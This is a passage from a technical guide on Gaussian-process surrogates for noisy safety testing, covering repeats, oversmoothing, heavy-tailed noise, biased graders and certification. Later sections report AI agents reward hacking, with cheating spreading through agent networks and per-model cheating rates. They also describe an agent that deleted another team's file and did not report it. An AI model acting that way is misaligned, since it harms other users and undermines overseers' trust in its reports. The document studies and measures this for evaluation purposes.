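The tester should repeat an earlier test when the noise at every untested input outweighs what a run there would reveal.

This condition accounts for only the next run. A new input may be worth more than it seems, because the tester can repeat it later. Binois and colleagues therefore compare short plans for the next few runs. One plan starts with a new input, followed by repeats, while the others start with repeats and include the new input later. The tester carries out only the first step of the best plan and then recalculates. Longer plans tend to lead to more repeats.

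On a curve with one input, where the standard deviation of the noise varied from 0.1 to 2.1, one of the two most accurate designs used only 60 different inputs in 500 runs. It ran some inputs up to 30 times and concentrated its runs where the noise was greatest.

Two larger simulators gave opposite results. One modelled an epidemic, in which chance decides whether an outbreak dies out quickly or infects much of the population. With 500 runs, designs with few and many repeats estimated the average outcome about equally well, but those with many repeats better captured how the noise varied. They also took less than five minutes to compute, compared with more than 13 for a design that almost never repeated an input, because a Gaussian process can combine repeated runs into one average.

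The other simulator estimated a company's revenue from its stock and reordering policies. Its noise was smaller relative to the real differences between inputs, and designs with more new inputs were more accurate. Binois and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the number of repeats to the noise estimated so far. On average, it used 1,086 different inputs in 2,000 runs, and it eventually matched the best design. A method set to average five runs per input explored far too little, although it finished in about a quarter of the time.

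When a tester is looking for a boundary, the best number of repeats per input changes during the campaign. Lyu and Ludkovski (2020), in *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, recommend few repeats while the search is exploring and more as it closes in on the boundary. By then the chosen inputs lie so close together that repeating one of them gives almost as much information as running several different ones, and the surrogate stays quick to fit because it has fewer distinct inputs.

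One of their methods sets a target for the standard deviation of the estimate. At each new input, it makes as many repeats as it can without pushing the standard deviation below the target. If even the smallest permitted number of repeats would push it below, the method lowers the target. The target is high early in the campaign, so a few runs reach it, while later inputs get many more. Another method extends the U_N formula to a batch of r repeats by replacing σ² with σ²/r. It then chooses the input and the number of repeats together, dividing the expected improvement by the computing time needed for the runs and for refitting the surrogate. At best, their methods reduced about 100,000 simulations to a few hundred different inputs with little loss of accuracy.

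How often a tester should repeat an input therefore also depends on how long a run takes. If a simulation takes a fraction of a second, refitting the surrogate after each one can take longer than the simulation. Running repeats in batches and refitting once per batch saves most of that time. If a robot trial takes ten minutes, the tester can refit after every trial with almost no added delay, and should repeat an input only when another reading there would be more useful than a reading at a new input.

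## Where the surrogate itself mislabels, and how to check it

At the crossing, the surrogate changed the label at 1.2 metres per second from "near miss" to "safe" because the readings on either side were higher. That correction is right if the low reading of 0.92 metres was due to noise. But if the latent gap at that speed is 0.90 metres, the single run gave the right label and the smoothing replaced it with a wrong one.

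Whether smoothing helps depends on how the latent gap changes between neighbouring speeds. The table shows, for three cases, how often each label at 1.2 metres per second would be wrong if the tester repeated the three-run campaign many times. The settings are the same as before (σ = 0.20 metres, a length scale of 0.3 metres per second and a prior mean of 1.2 metres).

| Latent gaps at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m/s | Right label at 1.2 m/s | Single-run label wrong | Denoised label wrong |
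|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 m | safe | 31% | 16% |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 m | near miss | 31% | 24% |
| 1.20, 0.90, 1.20 m | near miss | 31% | 76% |

In the first two cases the neighbours have the same latent gap, so their readings are useful evidence. In the last case the gap dips sharply, and using the neighbours more than doubles the error rate.

### Sharp changes in the outcome

Statisticians call this error oversmoothing. With these settings, the model predicts that the latent gap at 1.2 lies within about 0.2 metres of the average of its two neighbours. It assigns a probability of about one in a thousand to a dip of 0.30 metres or more, so it attributes most of the low reading to noise.

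More data at nearby speeds can make the wrong label look more certain. Suppose the tester adds ten runs at 1.0 and ten at 1.4, and the gap averages 1.20 metres at each speed. The weight on the reading at 1.2 falls from 0.41 to 0.21, and the estimated chance of a near miss there falls from 25% to 6%. The tester would then need seven more runs at 1.2, averaging 0.90 metres, to change the label back to "near miss".

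Tang and colleagues describe this as a practical limit of BEACON and similar methods. Their hardest case is an outcome that is nearly flat over most of the input range but jumps abruptly in a few places, as a material's properties can at a phase change. A standard Gaussian process has a stationary kernel, so the correlation between two inputs depends only on how far apart they are. The same length scale therefore applies everywhere, and one that suits the flat part is too long for the jumps.

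One remedy is to let the length scale vary. In input warping, the tester replaces x in the kernel with a function w(x) that rises steeply where the outcome changes quickly. Two inputs on either side of a jump then have very different values of w, so the outcome at one hardly affects the prediction at the other. Tang and colleagues also list neural networks trained jointly with the Gaussian process to learn a suitable representation of the inputs.

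These models can learn where a jump is only if some runs show it. If a rare behaviour occupies 1% of the input range and nearby runs give no sign of it, a tester needs about 300 random runs for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Tang and colleagues suggest spreading the starting runs more widely and scheduling extra exploration when a campaign stops finding new behaviours. Even a hit may not be enough, because a lone reading from a small region looks like a noisy one. Testers should therefore repeat a surprising run before they accept the surrogate's correction.

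Another remedy suits systems that switch between distinct ways of acting. The tester first classifies which way the system will act, then fits a separate model to the outcomes within each region. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) presents a version for tests that sometimes have no score. In its driving example, a car waits at a T-junction while another car approaches on the main road. The score is the closest distance between the two cars minus a safe distance of 20 metres, and a negative score is a failure. If the waiting car does not pull out, there is no distance to measure, and the test does not count as a failure.

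Their model combines a Gaussian process classifier with an ordinary Gaussian process:

P(failure at x) = P(a score exists at x) · P(score < 0 at x, if it exists).

A simpler fix is to fill in a fixed positive score wherever none exists, but this creates an artificial jump in the data. When Sadeghi and colleagues tried it, the fitted length scale became extremely short, which left the model very uncertain between runs. They compared both methods with a classifier trained only on whether each run failed, and stopped each method when its labels were certain enough or after 150 added runs.

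| Method | Formula with one input: failure probability (true value 3.7%) | Runs | T-junction: failure probability (true value 3.8%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify first, then fit scores | 3.6% | 56 | 3.8% | 81 |
| Fill in a fixed score | 1.9% | 20 | 3.7% | reached the limit |
| Classify failures only | 3.7% | reached the limit | 3.5% | reached the limit |

On the formula, the fill-in method stopped early and estimated half the true failure probability. The formula has two narrow failure regions of almost equal size, one right beside the artificial cliff, and Sadeghi and colleagues' results are consistent with a model that found one region and missed the other. At the T-junction, the fill-in method got the failure probability nearly right but identified the failing scenarios less accurately, with an F1 score of 0.92 compared with 1.00 for the two-stage model. A correct failure rate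 is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are correct.

Neither example had any noise, so the comparison shows only that the two-stage model handles cliffs. With noise, the classifier's prediction of which side of the cliff an input is on would also be uncertain for some inputs.

### Noise that breaks the model's assumptions

The standard formulas assume that the noise is normal, independent from run to run and equally large at every input. If the noise level varies, a single value of σ is too large for some inputs and too small for others. Suppose the simulator's σ is 0.05 metres at 1.2 metres per second and 0.20 metres at the other speeds. A model with the correct noise levels would put a weight of 0.92 on the reading at 1.2 metres per second and give an 88% chance of a near miss there, compared with 25% from the model with constant noise. Repeated runs at a few widely spaced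 inputs show whether the tester needs a model with varying noise.

Noise can also have heavy tails, which means very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Statisticians often describe such noise with a Student-t distribution. It has a scale, which corresponds to σ, and a number of degrees of freedom, ν. The smaller ν is, the heavier the tails. With ν = 3, about 3% of readings land more than four scale units from the centre, compared with about one in 16,000 for normal noise.

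In a standard Gaussian process, a reading pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it, so one wild reading can move the estimate across a boundary. If the model assumes Student-t noise instead, it multiplies the pull of a reading at distance r by

(ν + 1) / (ν + (r/σ)²).

With ν = 3, this factor is 1 for a reading one scale unit away and 1/7 for a reading five units away.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether such changes help to locate the boundary between two labels. They compared four models:

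- a standard Gaussian process
- a Gaussian process with Student-t noise
- a Student-t process, which assumes heavy tails for the latent outcome and the noise together
- a Gaussian process classifier that learned only from which side of the threshold each reading fell on

They used test functions with one, two and six inputs, and added four kinds of noise. Two were Student-t with ν = 3 and a scale of 10% or 50% of the function's range, and the third was a mixture of normal distributions. The fourth and hardest kind grew larger and heavier-tailed across the first input, its scale rising from 0.4 to 2 times the range. The table gives the share of the input range that each model put on the wrong side of the boundary for the six-input function after 1,000 runs.

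| Noise | Standard Gaussian process | With Student-t noise | Student-t process | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails, small | 3.81% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 7.99% |
| Heavy tails, large | 5.33% | 3.98% | 5.66% | 7.20% |
| Mixture of normals | 5.19% | 4.86% | 4.88% | 8.31% |
| Heavy tails, varying | 11.67% | 8.25% | 10.69% | 11.11% |

Across all three functions, the Gaussian process with Student-t noise had the lowest error in eight of the 12 combinations. The Student-t process was best in two, both with small noise, and the standard model and the classifier were best in one each. The classifier was best with one input and the hardest noise, where its error was 8.8%, compared with 15.7% for the standard model. The classifier ignores the size of each reading, which protects it from outliers but also discards information, and with six inputs this usually did more harm than good.

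Each figure comes from whichever of four rules for choosing the runs turned out best, so a tester who has to choose a rule in advance should expect somewhat larger errors. Some of the wins were also narrow. Student-t noise still looks like a good default, because the model estimates ν from the data and can return to nearly normal noise. When Lyu and colleagues tried it with purely normal noise, it did no worse than the standard model. It took two to three times as long to fit.

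Averaging repeated runs gives much of the same protection, because the noise in an average is closer to normal. In the study's financial examples, the standard Gaussian process did about as well as any other model once each input had 15 or more runs. With three runs per input, the model that did best on the two-asset option was constrained to increase with each asset's price, as the true function does. A tester who knows, for example, that starting the pedestrian farther away can only widen the gap can build that into the surrogate in the same way.

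A surrogate with Student-t noise discounts isolated extreme readings. This protects it against outliers, but in safety testing such a reading may be a real failure in a small region. Repeating the same input shows which it is, because an extreme result that comes back was not an outlier.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Runs are not independent if they share a source of error. A busy computer, for example, may delay every camera image in one session. If any two runs have errors with correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), the variance of the average of n runs is

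σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If measurement errors within a session have a correlation of ρ = 0.2 and a standard deviation of σ = 0.20 metres, the average of 100 runs has a standard deviation of 0.09 metres. A surrogate that assumes independent errors would calculate 0.02 metres. The 100 runs provide less information than five independent ones, and further runs in the same session add almost no information. The tester can spread repeats over different machines and days, run the inputs in random order, and give the surrogate a shared error term for each session.

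AI agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see other agents' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating is real behaviour, but 256 connected agents are not 256 independent runs. To measure how often such a group cheats, a tester should treat each network as one run and start a new network for every repeat.

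A bias that affects every run is harder to detect. If a sensor reports every gap 0.15 metres too short, the surrogate learns f(x) − 0.15. Nothing in the readings distinguishes the bias from the latent outcome, and more runs only reduce the surrogate's uncertainty around the wrong value.

Biased graders have the same effect on categories. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' runs. It checked the model against examples that people had identified by hand, but describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may still miss some cases. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This removes false alarms but cannot recover cases the review tool missed, and NIST asks readers to treat its figures as what the tool detected.

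To correct for both kinds of error, people also have to read a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. If the judge wrongly flags a share a of the clean runs and misses a share b of the bad ones, the tester can turn the earlier formula for judge errors around:

true rate = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

Estimates of low rates are very sensitive to false alarms. If a judge flags 1% of runs, misses 20% of bad runs and never flags a clean one, the true rate is 1.25%. If it instead flags 0.5% of clean runs, the true rate is 0.63%. The correction also assumes that the human reviewers are right and that the judge's error rates are the same for every system. If the judge misses more cheating by one model than by another, the tester needs to check its error rates separately for each model.

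### When the randomness is the behaviour

A surrogate can also filter out variation that belongs in the result. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from the tests in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

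The majority label over all the runs would be "does not cheat" for both models. If the rates stayed the same in deployment, Astra would cheat on about eight of every 1,000 tasks and Neon on about 80.

Suppose a tester codes cheating as 1 and honest work as 0, and Neon cheats at the same 8% rate in every scenario. A Gaussian process with constant noise would estimate a latent outcome of 0.08 and a noise standard deviation of about 0.27. Rounding the estimate to the nearest label would mark every scenario as honest, with the cheating counted as noise.

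The surrogate should instead model the rate r(x), using the counts of cheating and honest runs as data. On the logistic scale, a rate of 0.8% corresponds to a hidden score of −4.8 and a rate of 8.0% to −2.4. Both scores are far below 0, where the majority label changes, but the difference between them is large enough for the surrogate to estimate.

The rate for each scenario matters as well as the average. An average of 8% could mean that Neon cheats 8% of the time in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23, in which case a label for each scenario would describe its behaviour perfectly. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If Neon cheated at a uniform rate of 8%, it would cheat at least once in five runs on about a third of the variants, but in a majority of runs on only one variant in 200. Five runs are too few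 to estimate a low rate for one variant, so a surrogate that pools similar variants can help, as long as it returns rates.

Showing that a system rarely cheats takes many runs, even with pooling. If it never cheats in n independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its cheating rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.8% would therefore take about 375 runs without cheating.

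### Checking the labels

The most direct check is to rerun some inputs and keep the new runs out of the fit, because the surrogate has already adjusted to the data it learned from. The first inputs to rerun are those near a boundary and all those where the raw and denoised labels differ. If the latent gap at 1.2 metres per second is 0.90 metres, the average of 11 fresh runs has a 95% chance of falling below the threshold. It also helps to rerun a few random inputs whose labels seem certain, since oversmoothing can produce confident but wrong labels.

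A surrogate model's estimate of its own error can't replace measuring its true error. Lyu and colleagues compared the two for each model and found that they differed most where the model did worst. With few runs, for example, the classifier's true error rate was far higher than the rate expected from its own uncertainty.

Held-out runs can test the whole surrogate. The tester sets aside a random share of the inputs, fits the model to the rest and computes, for each held-out reading y,

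z = (y − m(x)) / √(s²(x) + σ²).

The formula includes the noise variance because y is a noisy reading. If the model is right, the values of z have a standard deviation of about 1, and about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. A much larger spread means that the model is overconfident, and a much smaller one usually means that σ is too high. All the runs at one input have to go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the model is tested on inputs it was fitted to.

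A few held-out runs may not reveal an error. If the tester predicts the gap at 1.2 metres per second from the other two crossing runs, the estimate is 1.20 metres and the standard deviation for a new reading is 0.26. The actual reading of 0.92 gives z = −1.1, which is within the normal range even if the dip is real. With many held-out inputs, the tester can plot z against walking speed and look for stretches where the errors all have the same sign. Such stretches suggest oversmoothing even when the overall spread looks right.

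Held-out labels need more care than held-out numbers, because even a perfect denoised label would agree with the label from one new run only 69% of the time in a scenario with a margin of half a standard deviation. Checking the predicted probabilities is fairer. At 1.2 metres per second, the surrogate predicts a 36% chance of a near miss on the next run. If the tester collects 100 inputs with predictions close to 36% and runs each once, between about 26 and 46 should show a near miss. A count of 60 would mean the probabilities are wrong.

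This checks the forecast for the next run. To check the 25% chance that the latent gap itself is below the threshold, the tester must repeat each input enough times to establish its correct label. If the surrogate gives 40 inputs a probability of about 25%, roughly ten of them should be near misses.

Published results should show the raw and denoised labels side by side, so that readers can see what the surrogate changed. If 11 fresh runs of the crossing at 1.2 metres per second averaged 0.90 metres and eight of them were near misses, a report might contain the following:

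| | First campaign | With 11 fresh runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 1 near miss in 1 run | 9 near misses in 12 runs |
| Denoised label | safe | near miss |
| Estimated latent gap and its standard deviation | 1.09 m, 0.13 m | 0.93 m, 0.05 m |
| Chance that the latent gap is a near miss | 25% | 89% |
| Average of the fresh runs alone and its standard deviation | none | 0.90 m, 0.06 m |

The report should also give the noise level and the length scale, so that a reader who doubts them can work out how the label would change. The tester should keep the first denoised label in the record after correcting it, because the share of denoised labels that fresh runs overturn is the best available estimate of how often the surrogate mislabels similar inputs.

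### Searching with the surrogate and certifying with real runs

Even a surrogate that passes these checks can be wrong about a particular input. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, argue that predictions may guide a search without restriction but that certified conclusions should rest only on real evaluations. They write about searches for good designs, such as materials or neural networks, where a surrogate predicts each candidate's performance. Their argument also applies to testing, because a denoised label is partly a prediction too.

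Ma and Zhao prove that if a search computes its confidence intervals, eliminations and stopping decisions from real evaluations alone, all its certified conclusions are correct with at least the chosen probability. A poor surrogate wastes runs on the wrong candidates, but the guarantee holds however bad the surrogate is.

They also prove that the guarantee can fail completely when predictions are counted as measurements. In their example, a search with only two candidates certifies the wrong one every time without a single real evaluation. Something similar could happen at the crossing if a tester entered the surrogate's own estimate of 1.09 metres as a new reading at 1.2 metres per second and refitted the model. The estimate would stay the same, but its uncertainty would shrink. After 13 such entries and no new drives, the estimated chance of a near miss would drop from 25% to below 5%.

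A denoised label does use real runs, but at other inputs. Ma and Zhao partly allow for this. If the outcome has a known structure, such as a known degree of smoothness, valid confidence intervals can draw on runs at several inputs. But the certificate then depends on that assumption, and a sharp dip at 1.2 metres per second violates it. A tester who cannot vouch for the smoothness needs runs at that speed to certify its label.

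This can take a very large number of runs. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that 100 scenario labels are all correct, and each has a margin of half a standard deviation. Allowing each label a 0.05% chance of error takes about 44 runs per scenario, or 4,400 in all. With margins of 2.5 standard deviations, two runs per scenario would be enough. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, the task was to choose the best of 1,152 settings for a machine-learning model. Certifying a choice to within 5% of the range of scores took 480,555 evaluations on average, and all ten certificates were correct. A search that recommended a setting without certifying it used 340 evaluations.

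The 340-evaluation search still reported only measured values. In the same experiment, relying on a biased surrogate without checking it led to the choice of a setting with a predicted score of 0.43 but an actual score of 0.34.

The number of evaluations a surrogate can save depends on what the tester wants to certify. Ma and Zhao prove that for a fixed list of candidates with no shared structure, predictions cannot reduce the evidence needed for certification, because every candidate needs its own. Much the same limit applies to a tester who has to certify a label for every scenario in a fixed suite. A surrogate saves more when any good example will do, as when a tester needs only some confirmed failures. In a search for neural networks in the top 1%, random selection needs about 100 evaluations per success. Ma and Zhao's surrogate ranked 100 candidates at a time, and they evaluated only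 its top choice, which took about four evaluations per success. Training and checking the surrogate took another 320 evaluations. For 100 successes, the total was about one fourteenth of the evaluations needed with random selection.

The saving depends on a check that imitates how the tester will use the surrogate. Ma and Zhao draw a pool of candidates, evaluate the surrogate's top choice for real, and repeat this 120 times. Checking random candidates can be badly misleading. Two of their models, built in the same way, overestimated about 25% of random candidates by more than the allowed margin. But when they took each model's top choice from 1,000 candidates, one model never overestimated it by that much and the other always did. A tester who uses a surrogate to find the safest or most dangerous scenarios should therefore check the scenarios it selects as well as a random sample.

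A passed check applies only to the surrogate the tester checked and to similar candidates. Refitting the surrogate invalidates the check, and an adaptive campaign refits it after every run or batch. The practical course is to finish the search, freeze the surrogate and then use the remaining runs to check it. When Ma and Zhao kept their surrogates but changed the target the networks had to meet, they repeated the check with another 120 evaluations, and all 24 renewed guarantees held.
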